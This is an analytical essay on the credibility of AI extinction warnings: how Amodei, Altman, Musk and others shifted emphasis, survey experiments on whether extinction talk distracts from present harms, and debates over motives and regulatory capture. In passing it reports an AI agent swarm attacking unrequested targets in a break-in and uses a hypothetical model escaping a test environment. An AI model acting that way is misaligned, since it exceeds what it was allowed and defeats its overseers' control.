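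Other speakers present the dangers together, as Hendrycks did after the extinction statement of 2023. Listeners may see a coherent view or a list chosen to appeal to everyone. The view is coherent if the speaker can give each danger its own odds, timing and evidence, and if the odds are consistent. Extinction can't be more likely than serious harm overall, because extinction is itself a serious harm. But a speaker can consistently call widespread fraud nearly certain and put the odds of extinction at 10%.

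*Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Dario Amodei published in June 2026, covers a range of dangers and makes clear which one each policy request is meant to address. It compares current AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, which can kill many people if companies make them badly, and proposes mandatory testing and a government power to block unsafe models. It adds that AI may later resemble nuclear material, "a threat to humanity rather than 'just' a threat to public safety", and might then need stricter rules.

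In all of these cases, it matters whether the speaker has changed their view or only their emphasis, meaning which danger they talk about. A view covers how likely, how soon and how bad the speaker thinks a danger is, and what they think people should do about it. Speakers show a change of view most clearly when they state the old belief, the new one and the reason for the difference. Hinton's revised forecast of 2023 included both the old belief and the new one.

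### Falling back on a smaller claim

Critics sometimes accuse speakers of defending a bold claim by falling back on a modest one. Philosophers call this a *motte-and-bailey*, after a medieval castle whose residents retreated from an open courtyard, the bailey, to a fortified mound, the motte, when attacked. For example, a campaigner might say that AI will kill everyone and, when a skeptic objects, point out that chatbots have deceived people in tests. Once the skeptic agrees, the campaigner repeats the original claim as though the skeptic had accepted it.

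The usual reply is that one cause can produce harms of many sizes. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI models develop strange behaviors for many reasons, and that some of these behaviors will be destructive, "first to individual humans at a small scale" and later, as models become more capable, perhaps to humanity as a whole. On this view, a speaker who answers a question about extinction with a small incident is giving evidence for the larger claim.

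Whether that works depends on the incident. In an invented example, a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that developers can't reliably control their models. The listener gives extinction a 20% chance if they can't and no chance if they can, which makes 6% overall. Then a model breaks out of a test environment. If a break-out is 90% likely with poor control and 30% likely with good control, Bayes' rule raises the listener's estimate of poor control from 30% to about 56%, and the estimate of extinction to about 11%. An incident that does little harm can therefore be good evidence of extinction risk.

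By contrast, a chatbot is about as likely to write a scam email at a criminal's request whether or not developers can control their models' goals, so such an email leaves the listener's estimate near 6%. Lost jobs fall in between. They would suggest that AI can do much of what people do, which the argument for extinction requires, but would give no evidence of whether AI has dangerous goals. Speakers who list every harm as a sign of the same danger are therefore open to the charge, even if some of their examples are sound.

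A shared cause also doesn't make the largest harm likely. Kitchen fires and fires that destroy cities start the same way, but very few kitchen fires destroy a city. A speaker still has to explain why the harm would grow that large.

Smaller harms can also contribute to larger ones even when the two have different causes. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse. False news, for example, might make it harder for governments to cooperate during a pandemic. This gives a speaker another reason to discuss misinformation and extinction together, but the speaker then has to defend every step in a longer chain of events.

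Some shifts happen because the words are vague. Axios notes that "doom" means literal extinction to some people, and the collapse of civilization or a loss of control over society to others. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found similarly loose wording on both sides of the debate. Bengio appears to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in one article, and critics of the warnings also mix up harms of very different sizes. A speaker can therefore move from extinction to something milder without noticing, and a listener who notices may suspect a trick.

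### Amodei on jobs, catastrophe and slowing down

Amodei's record is unusually easy to follow because he has published long essays and given interviewers numbers and dates. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025), he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. On 17 September, an interviewer at an Axios event asked for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

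In the headlines, Amodei went from warning about unemployment to warning about catastrophe in less than four months, but he was answering a different question, and there is no sign that his view had changed. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) notes that he had given the 25% figure before, and he had signed the extinction statement two years before his warning about jobs.

His answer did shift the scale in a less obvious way. Axios explained p(doom) to its readers as the chance that AI destroys humanity, but Amodei gave the odds of things going very badly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published in January 2026, the dangers include mass unemployment and a dictator who uses AI to seize power, and humanity would survive both. People who quote the 25% as his estimate of extinction are making a stronger claim than he did.

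In that essay, Amodei also wrote that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 used language reminiscent of religion and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it, which made a backlash inevitable. He called misaligned AI a real risk but denied that disaster was inevitable, or even probable from first principles. He said much stronger policy action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today".

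In May 2026 Amodei sounded more cheerful about jobs. At a financial industry event he invoked the *Jevons paradox*, the idea that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, total demand for it may rise. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, people will do the other 10% and become far more productive. He immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause a "big disruption". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, suggested that either new evidence had changed Amodei's mind or the gloomy message had become too damaging socially and politically.

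Three weeks later, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs predictions* that the two men were admitting they had been wrong. Altman did admit it, but Rogelberg quotes no such admission from Amodei. The article also gives Amodei's original claim as 50% of white-collar jobs, when he had said 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs, which makes his retreat look larger than it was.

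In June, Amodei wrote that there was a "decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss, and that this might be an intrinsic property of the technology. He said he had warned about jobs so that governments and companies could adapt, not to be a "prophet of doom". Since the May remarks included a warning and the June essay included hope, this looks more like a change of emphasis than two changes of view in two months. Even so, the May remarks alone would have given people a rosier impression of his views than the June essay.

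In September 2026, by contrast, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that over the previous few months he had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. And in the break-in at Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

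His warning escalated in how soon he expected the danger and how much he wanted done about it, but hardly in scale, because the danger he put a date on was far smaller than extinction. The shift also meets the test for a change of view. He had announced in January what kind of evidence would justify stronger action, so it is harder to accuse him of inventing a reason afterwards, although he still judged for himself that the evidence was strong enough.

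Amodei wrote that slowing down "made little sense back then", when the 2023 pause letter called for it, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Someone who had signed the letter might still feel that Amodei had criticized people for demanding too much and then moved most of the way toward their position.

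*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Altman and Musk endorsed the call for a slowdown within hours, while the investor Chamath Palihapitiya described it as a case for concentrating power in Anthropic.

In November, Amodei (2026) repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI companies should slow down, but he rejected a pause. He also objected to thinking of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and said the right choices could make the risks very small. Listeners who remember his earlier 25% figure might take this as a retreat. But the two statements are compatible if the 25% allows for bad choices. For example, if good choices have a 70% chance and carry a 2% risk, and bad choices have a 30% chance and carry an 80% risk, the overall risk is about 25%. Amodei has not published such a breakdown,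 so listeners can't tell whether he still holds the earlier figure.

### Altman's warnings and reassurances

Sam Altman's record is longer and harder to interpret. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The same year, he told a conference that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Shin (2023) considered this remark at least partly a joke. In January 2023, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT* (Bove, 2023) reported that Altman described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". He signed the extinction statement four months later.

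In June 2025 Altman published "The Gentle Singularity", an essay in which he said the takeoff toward superintelligence had already started and described it in reassuring terms. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thezvi thanked him for sharing his thoughts but objected that the essay tried to persuade people all would be fine, "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". The objection is about emphasis, since a person can think AI might kill everyone and also expect a good outcome. But an essay that dwells on the good outcome leaves a different impression from a statement that mentions only extinction.

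Altman has also asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" about AI. Platformer found this hard to reconcile with the decade he and other company heads had spent talking about AI in existential terms, and noticed some of the same language in the post calling for calm. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* similarly complains that AI company founders seem baffled when the public takes them at their word.

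Altman clearly changed his view on jobs. In May 2026 he said he had been "pretty wrong" and had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He stated his old belief, his new one and the reason for the change. He also defended having raised the risk and said it might still happen. Tech Brew asked whether he and Amodei had really reconsidered or were limiting the damage as public opinion of AI soured.

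Two months later, Altman became more worried about security. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He said it might be necessary to pace AI development so that society had time to harden itself against new capabilities. So when he agreed with Amodei in September that "we need to pace the frontier", he was extending a position he had taken in July, when he gave the break-in as his reason. This doesn't show whether he had also become more worried about extinction.

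Apart from his half-joke in 2015, Altman doesn't say in any of these statements how likely he thinks extinction is. He may have become less worried after 2023 and more worried after July 2026, or he may have held the same view throughout and voiced whichever part of it suited the occasion. Listeners who distrust him will tend to assume the second. He could have made that assumption harder to hold by giving a rough estimate each time, as Amodei did in 2025.

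In June 2023 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru questioned the credibility of people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers, according to Swoboda and colleagues. The switch alone is weak grounds for distrust, since a powerful technology could plausibly be both very useful and very dangerous. A speaker who praised AI to investors and warned about it only to legislators would give better grounds.

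Amodei doubts that these warnings have done much to turn the public against AI. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in August, he blamed a much older distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry, which leads people to suspect "some new way to screw them over". He may be right, but he has an obvious interest in the answer, and the polls that show low opinions of AI don't measure how much each leader's warnings contributed.

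### Musk, Yudkowsky and Soares

Elon Musk's view seems to have changed less than his tone. He signed the pause letter in 2023 and has put the risk as high as 20%. In July 2025, after releasing a new model, he said AI would most likely be good, and that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the chance that it wouldn't be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. In September 2026 he answered Amodei's call to slow down with "Dario is right". A 20% risk is consistent with "most likely good", but listeners may still find it odd that he sounded resigned to a possible disaster in 2025 and the next year supported slowing down to avoid it.

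Yudkowsky and Soares have kept to the message of their book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares criticized even the letter "Pacing the Frontier" for playing down the danger. Critics can't fairly accuse them of hiding behind a smaller claim. Someone who dismissed them in 2025 and became worried in 2026 would also find them making the same argument.

A message that never changes doesn't show listeners how the speaker responds to evidence. A doctor who gives every patient the same diagnosis may be right about one of them, but even that patient learns little from it. Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably answer that their argument rests on how engineers build AI, which has changed little. To convince a skeptic that they aren't just stubborn, they could say in advance what discovery would lower their estimate of the risk.

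### Whether extinction warnings distract people from smaller harms

Hendrycks, Amodei and others who warn of a range of dangers assume that people can worry about several at once. According to the distraction hypothesis, people can't, or at least their worry about extinction will crowd out the rest. Hoes and Gilardi designed their three experiments to test this hypothesis.

In three experiments in 2024, people read headlines about extinction, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, or they read none. The extinction headlines slightly raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. The first experiment, on 1 February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers balanced the samples by ideology and gender.

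If the distraction hypothesis were true, the same headlines should have lowered concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi asked people whether AI can cause those harms, how likely they are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the difference between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none. The last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant when this figure is below 0.05.

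| Question about present harms | Experiment | Difference | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | February | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 5 | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them, 1 to 10 | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years, 1 to 10 | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
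| Impact if they occurred, 1 to 10 | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occurred, 1 to 10 | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven differences are increases, including the only significant one, from February. That increase is the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Reading about a very powerful AI may make people think AI can do more of everything. The one decrease, 0.42 points in May, supports the hypothesis and narrowly misses significance, but the larger June experiment did not reproduce it.

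The June results also limit how large a distraction effect could be. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 0.3 points on each ten-point question. All three differences were slightly positive, so a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely. Headlines like these don't make the average reader much less concerned about present harms, at least not straight away.

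People in every group, including those who had just read about extinction, rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though extinction would clearly be worse. They may have rated everything serious near the top of the scale, or they may not have pictured extinction literally. Either way, a ten-point scale is a poor measure of how much worse one danger is than another.

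Another weakness of using ratings to test for distraction is that someone can rate both dangers eight out of ten but can't spend the same hour or donation on both. The first two experiments also asked people to rank the harms, which is closer to a real choice, but the published test of the distraction hypothesis relies on the ratings. The article's title states that extinction narratives do not distract, but in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says more carefully that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

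### The attention of legislators and journalists

Many critics were worried more about institutions than about individual readers. *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that people should "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and their complaint was partly about who gets to shape regulation. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee also said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Legislatures and newspapers have limited time and space, so extinction warnings could distract them from immediate harms even if every citizen stayed equally worried about both.

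Hoes and Gilardi did not measure that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats their result as evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, that individuals lose interest in present harms, but considers the effect on funding, regulation and institutions' agendas an open question.

Swoboda and colleagues broke the institutional version of the distraction argument into steps. For it to hold, talk of extinction would have to increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies steer discussion toward the future, or lead politicians to legislate for future AI. Those effects would then have to draw attention from present harms. They found little support for any of this. California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order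 on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Searches for AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased, and organizations working on AI ethics continued to get funding.

These examples show that politicians kept working on present harms, but not that they did as much as they would have without the extinction warnings. Interest in everything about AI rose after ChatGPT's release, so attention to bias could have grown, but by less than it would have without the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues use ChatGPT to explain why investment rose alongside fears of extinction, and the same explanation weakens their argument here. They also concede that some tradeoffs are real. For instance, removing biased material from training data may help with present harms but do nothing about extinction. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the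 pause letter.

News coverage of the 2023 extinction statement is weak evidence against the claim that it distracted from smaller harms at the time. If some outlets left it off their homepages, as CNN complained, it can't have displaced much other coverage there. The story was far bigger in September 2026. A researcher could compare the number of articles and legislative hearings on fraud, bias and lost jobs in the weeks before and after that burst of news. A fall would support the critics, particularly if coverage of other technology stories held steady.

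People who fear extinction also call smaller issues distractions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complained that many American policymakers either ignore the risks of AI or are distracted by "the usual tired old hot-button issues". The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* interprets this as dismissing concerns about the water and energy that data centers use, and expects it to alienate environmentalists. A speaker who ranks harms this way risks losing listeners who care most about the lower-ranked ones, even if they would have accepted that both kinds matter. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to *Nature*'s editorial, asks why people can't care about short-term risks, long-term risks and the connections between them.

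### How to test the cost of changing scale

Hoes and Gilardi varied what people read, but not what a particular speaker had said before, so their results can't show whether Amodei or Altman lost trust by changing subject. The press reactions can't show this either, because journalists notice inconsistencies that most of the public never hears about.

An experiment could separate the effect of moving between extinction and smaller harms from the effect of the messages themselves. Everyone would read two interviews about AI a week apart, one about lost jobs and one about extinction. For some participants the same expert would give both interviews, and for others two different experts would. Both groups would read the same words in the same order, so if the expert in the second interview got lower ratings when they had also given the first, the change of scale would be the likely cause. Half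 of each group would read the extinction interview first, and in it the interviewer would challenge the claim about extinction.

Some of the people who read two interviews with the same expert would also read the expert's reason for the change, such as a recent incident. A final group would read one interview in which the expert discusses both dangers, gives odds for each and explains how they are connected. Everyone would then rate the danger of extinction, the danger to jobs, and the expert's knowledge and honesty. They would also get a chance to write to a representative.

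This makes seven groups. Each group needs roughly 16(*s*/*d*)² people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about what Field found on a five-point scale, and a difference of 0.25 points, each group needs about 370 people, or about 2,600 in total. Each of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments had more participants than that.

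If trust fell only when the expert gave no reason for the change, speakers could avoid most of the loss of trust by explaining it. If trust fell even when the expert gave a good reason, a campaigner who expects to talk about extinction later would do better to mention it from the start. Separate ratings of the expert's knowledge and honesty would also show whether listeners who notice a change think the expert was mistaken before or is being dishonest now.

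## How audiences judge the motives behind a warning

Listeners who doubt a speaker often look for a motive, and it's easy to find one for people who warn of extinction from AI. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public while some of their leaders and researchers were warning how dangerous AI could become. Some people took these warnings as admissions and others as advertising, depending on what they thought the speakers had to gain or lose.

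### Arguing against one's own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether a speaker with a bad reputation could persuade people by arguing against his own interest. Students read an interview in which either a criminal called Joe "The Shoulder" Napolitano or a respected public official discussed the courts. When the criminal argued for more lenient courts, he persuaded almost nobody, and opinions moved slightly away from his. When he argued for stricter courts, which could only hurt him, he was about as persuasive as the official. Readers presumably still thought little of him but saw no reason for him to lie.

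Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken studied a less extreme case in 1978. People read a political candidate's speech favoring environmental protection at the expense of business. The speech persuaded them more when the candidate's background or audience had led them to expect the opposite view.

Eagly and colleagues distinguished two reasons for discounting a speaker. *Knowledge bias* is the suspicion that a speaker's background has given them a one-sided picture, which weakens the expertise part of their credibility. *Reporting bias* is the suspicion that speakers know better but say what suits them, which weakens the honesty part. Audiences may suspect knowledge bias in a researcher who has spent ten years among colleagues who expect a catastrophe, and reporting bias in an executive who needs investors. Resigning from a company helps reduce suspicion of reporting bias, but it doesn't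 change the background that makes people suspect knowledge bias.

In both experiments, people could easily tell which position served the speaker, but with AI they often can't. A tobacco executive who says cigarettes kill is clearly speaking against his own interest, because the danger adds nothing to the product's appeal. But customers pay for AI because it is capable, and greater capability is also what would make it dangerous. An AI company's warning could therefore both scare off customers and impress investors.

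### What different speakers stand to gain

When a company head warns of extinction while raising money, the warning will persuade listeners who think mainly about the customers it frightens, but those who think mainly about the investors it impresses will be suspicious. In focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

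When a company head asks for regulation, listeners can check whom the rule would hurt. A mandatory $5 million safety test, for example, would cost a company with $10 billion in annual revenue 0.05% of that revenue, and a startup with $10 million half its revenue. The large company might welcome the test because it would keep out competitors. Asking for a rule that covered only the most powerful models would be better evidence of sincerity, because that rule would cost the large company more and the startup nothing.

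Academics such as Bengio have no AI company to promote, although fame brings them invitations, grants and influence. Some of them also hurt their own reputations by warning about AI. Bengio and Hinton helped invent the methods behind current AI, so calling it dangerous reflects badly on their life's work.

Employees who resign can give up a lot of money. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, recalls that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to promise not to criticize OpenAI when he left in 2024, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions.

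Bayes' rule shows why it matters what a speaker stands to lose by giving a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that any given speaker privately fears extinction. The table uses invented figures for how often speakers in each position would issue a warning if they were afraid and if they weren't. The last column gives the listener's estimate, after hearing the warning, of the chance that the speaker is afraid.

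| Speaker | Would warn if afraid | Would warn if not afraid | Chance the speaker is afraid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company head seeking investors | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| Company head asking for a rule that mainly burdens rivals | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Company head asking for a rule that delays their own next model | 20% | 2% | 81% |
| Academic | 40% | 10% | 63% |
| Employee who resigns and gives up shares | 5% | 0.2% | 91% |

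Resignation is the most convincing warning in the table, even though only one frightened employee in twenty resigns, because an employee who wasn't afraid would almost never do it. The ratio between the two columns determines how convincing a warning is. Staying at a company is weak evidence of what an employee believes, since most frightened employees stay too. With these figures, the listener should still put the chance that an employee who stays is afraid at 29%.

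The table covers only sincerity. Someone who gives up a fortune over a belief has shown that they hold it, but the belief may still be wrong.

### How far people trust AI companies

The heads of AI companies start with little public trust. In Quinnipiac University Poll results from 30 September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders (45% had none at all and 29% "not so much"), while 24% trusted them either "some" (21%) or "a lot" (3%).

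In the same poll, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. This group and the group that distrusts the leaders of AI companies add up to 147% of the sample, so at least 47% must belong to both. Distrusting these leaders evidently doesn't stop people from worrying about AI, and it may be one of the reasons they worry.

The Seismic Foundation found milder distrust in June 2025, when it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the foundation, report that 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. Comparing this survey with Quinnipiac's doesn't show that trust fell over the following year, because Quinnipiac surveyed only Americans and asked about company leaders, who may be less popular than developers.

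Gallup (2026) has asked Americans about trust for several years, so its figures are better for judging change. In 2026, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the levels of 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Gallup's question covers any business that uses AI, including banks that screen loan applications with it as well as AI developers such as OpenAI.

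These questions also measure different kinds of trust. A person can believe that an executive is honest about a danger and still not want that executive in charge of it. In May 2026, for example, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) quoted Musk's statement that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear warheads. The warning resonated with many respondents, but most of them did not trust Musk to manage the risk.

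None of these pollsters asked whether the warnings are sincere, exaggerated or promotional. The closest result is from a 2023 survey of chief executives at a Yale University event. Futurism reports that 42% of them said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, and 42% called the risk overblown. But the survey covered business leaders rather than the public, and those who call a risk overblown may think the people warning about it are honestly mistaken. A better question would ask whether company heads believe their warnings and describe the danger accurately, believe them but exaggerate, or don't believe them. Until pollsters ask something like that, nobody knows how much of the public shares newspaper columnists' suspicions.

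### Advertising, distraction and regulatory capture

Critics suspect that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products through fear, to distract people from the harm the companies already do, and to get rules that would shut out competitors.

Serazio (2026), a media scholar at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of extinction can work as advertising. Serazio reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilization. Such a system would surely also be able to handle everyday tasks like answering email. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The risks may be real, and the warnings can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speakers intend it.

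Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He says technology companies have spent years promoting the myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary understanding, and now seem to believe it themselves. He complains that reporters assumed the people who build AI must know best, and hardly asked why Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, should be treated as an authority on the future of humanity. In Eagly and colleagues' terms, Ball suspects knowledge bias more than reporting bias.

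In Undark in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the law professor Ryan Calo raised the suspicion that such warnings distract from AI's present problems. Calo knew many of the signatories and thought most of them were sincere, but argued that market forces were also at work, writing that "Doomsaying is great marketing." Fixing biased software, lost jobs and energy use takes a company's money and staff. Calo predicted that a campaign against extinction would require only some vague white papers, a few workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

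*Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets the rules or the regulators to serve its own interests. Some people suspect that large AI companies call the technology dangerous so that the government will trust only them with it. Alexander considers this suspicion the most popular of the three. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase to describe the legislation that Amodei outlined in November 2026, two months after Amodei first called for a slowdown.

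These suspicions are hard to reconcile. A company that wanted to distract people from its conduct would want regulators to leave it alone, while one that wanted to capture regulation would want them to act. Both could be true if the company wanted strict rules for future models and none for present harms, but a critic who makes both accusations should say which rules the company wants and which it opposes. Calo partly does this. He points out that Altman signed the statement on extinction and also threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe if its rules became too burdensome. The threat casts doubt on Altman's sincerity, but also on the idea that OpenAI welcomed heavy regulation as a way to keep competitors out.

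### Are independent experts worried too?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls all three stories "clearly false." He argues that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly dumb.

To support the first reason, Alexander cites a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2024. It covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

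Company employees alone can't account for that result. Even if one in five respondents worked for an AI company and all of them gave a figure of 10% or more, about 38% of the others would still have had to do the same to bring the total above half.

The wording of the question matters because people could survive disempowerment. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the question in an earlier AI Impacts survey, in which half of the researchers put the chance at 5% or more. The article also linked the survey to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has become increasingly concerned about AI. A researcher who had never thought about extinction might write down 5% or 10% because a form asked for a number.

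An open question produces a very different result. Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and three colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), 3% named existential risk. That headline is wrong because each researcher could name only one thing, so the 3% would not include someone who worries about extinction but more about surveillance.

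Both results can be true. If the two samples represented the same researchers, at least 47% of them would see a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment and still name something else as their main worry. That is odd, because it's hard to think of anything worse. Some researchers may think the danger is too far in the future to worry about, and others may not hold their estimates very firmly. The two surveys undermine both the idea that only the companies take extinction seriously and the idea that most AI scientists are terrified of it.

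To show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, Alexander would need answers from company employees and independent researchers to the same question. His individual examples are mixed. Bengio is a good one, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak freely, and Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, joined its board in September 2026. Alexander's best example may be Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. If commercial interest explained the warnings, LeCun should be giving them too.

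Other technology executives don't fit the pattern either. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have all played down the danger, though their companies also profit from AI. A critic could answer that a startup needs to sound revolutionary to attract money, while an established company needs to sound safe. That's possible, but if both warnings and reassurances count as marketing, then neither is evidence of a marketing plan.

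Ball could accept all of this and still say that independent experts have absorbed a story that the industry told first. Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender, who has complained about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". The complaint is fair, since knowing how to train a language model doesn't make someone good at predicting what it will do to society. But Ball also mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's warnings, which weakens the claim that the story came from the industry. Bostrom is a philosopher, Hawking was a physicist, and the book came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. If every outsider who agrees with the industry counts as misled by it, no survey of outsiders could count against Ball's view.

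### Did the leaders believe it before they had companies?

Alexander's second reason is strongest for Amodei. On 27 October 2013, Amodei discussed strategy with Yudkowsky and others, and a 62-page record of the discussion survives. He did not work in technology then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, but he was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he hoped that organizations could cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field.

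That year Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. In a *New Yorker* passage that Alexander quotes, Hedley described proposing a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Greg Brockman, the company's president, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. The story supports both sides, because Amodei apparently wanted companies to cooperate on safety long before he called for a slowdown in 2026, while a colleague couldn't see how that would help the business.

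Amodei's fear dates from 2013, years before he founded his company, so he can't have invented it to sell shares in that company. Altman's warnings go back to early 2015, only months before OpenAI launched that December, so they are weaker evidence of sincerity. OpenAI then presented itself as a safer developer of AI, which probably helped it attract staff and donors. Serazio argues roughly that a sincere belief can be good for business.

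Having held a belief for years also doesn't explain why someone talks about it now. An executive can sincerely hold both frightening and hopeful beliefs, and mention whichever are useful at the time. To detect this, a listener would have to compare what the executive tells investors, legislators and the public in the same month. If the warnings are equally blunt to all three, convenience is a poor explanation for them.

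### Would the plot make sense?

Alexander's third reason is the weakest evidence of the three, because companies sometimes do foolish things. But it raises a fair question about what the companies gain and lose by frightening people.

It is uncertain whether AI companies gain from warnings of extinction. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people rate AI as slightly more capable of catastrophe, so a warning can make the technology seem more powerful. None of the critics shows that this leads anyone to buy or invest. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes that included efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. The companies apparently don't expect fear to sell chatbots to television viewers. Investors, though, could well find a product exciting because it might change the world, even for the worse.

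Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that alarming talk from company heads could backfire by leading voters to demand regulation. It also quotes Paul Keary, who runs the consultancy Teneo, as saying that some executives are genuinely concerned. The Irish Times' *AI has an awful image problem* (April 2026) reported the arrest of a 20-year-old man after a firebomb attack on Altman's home in San Francisco. According to federal officials cited in the article, the man had a document warning of humanity's extinction. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the incendiary rhetoric of "doomers", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI doomsday projections*.

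Lehane's complaint is hard to reconcile with a plan by OpenAI to advertise through fear, unless the company wanted to be the only one frightening people. It is consistent with OpenAI having lost control of a message its own leaders helped to spread.

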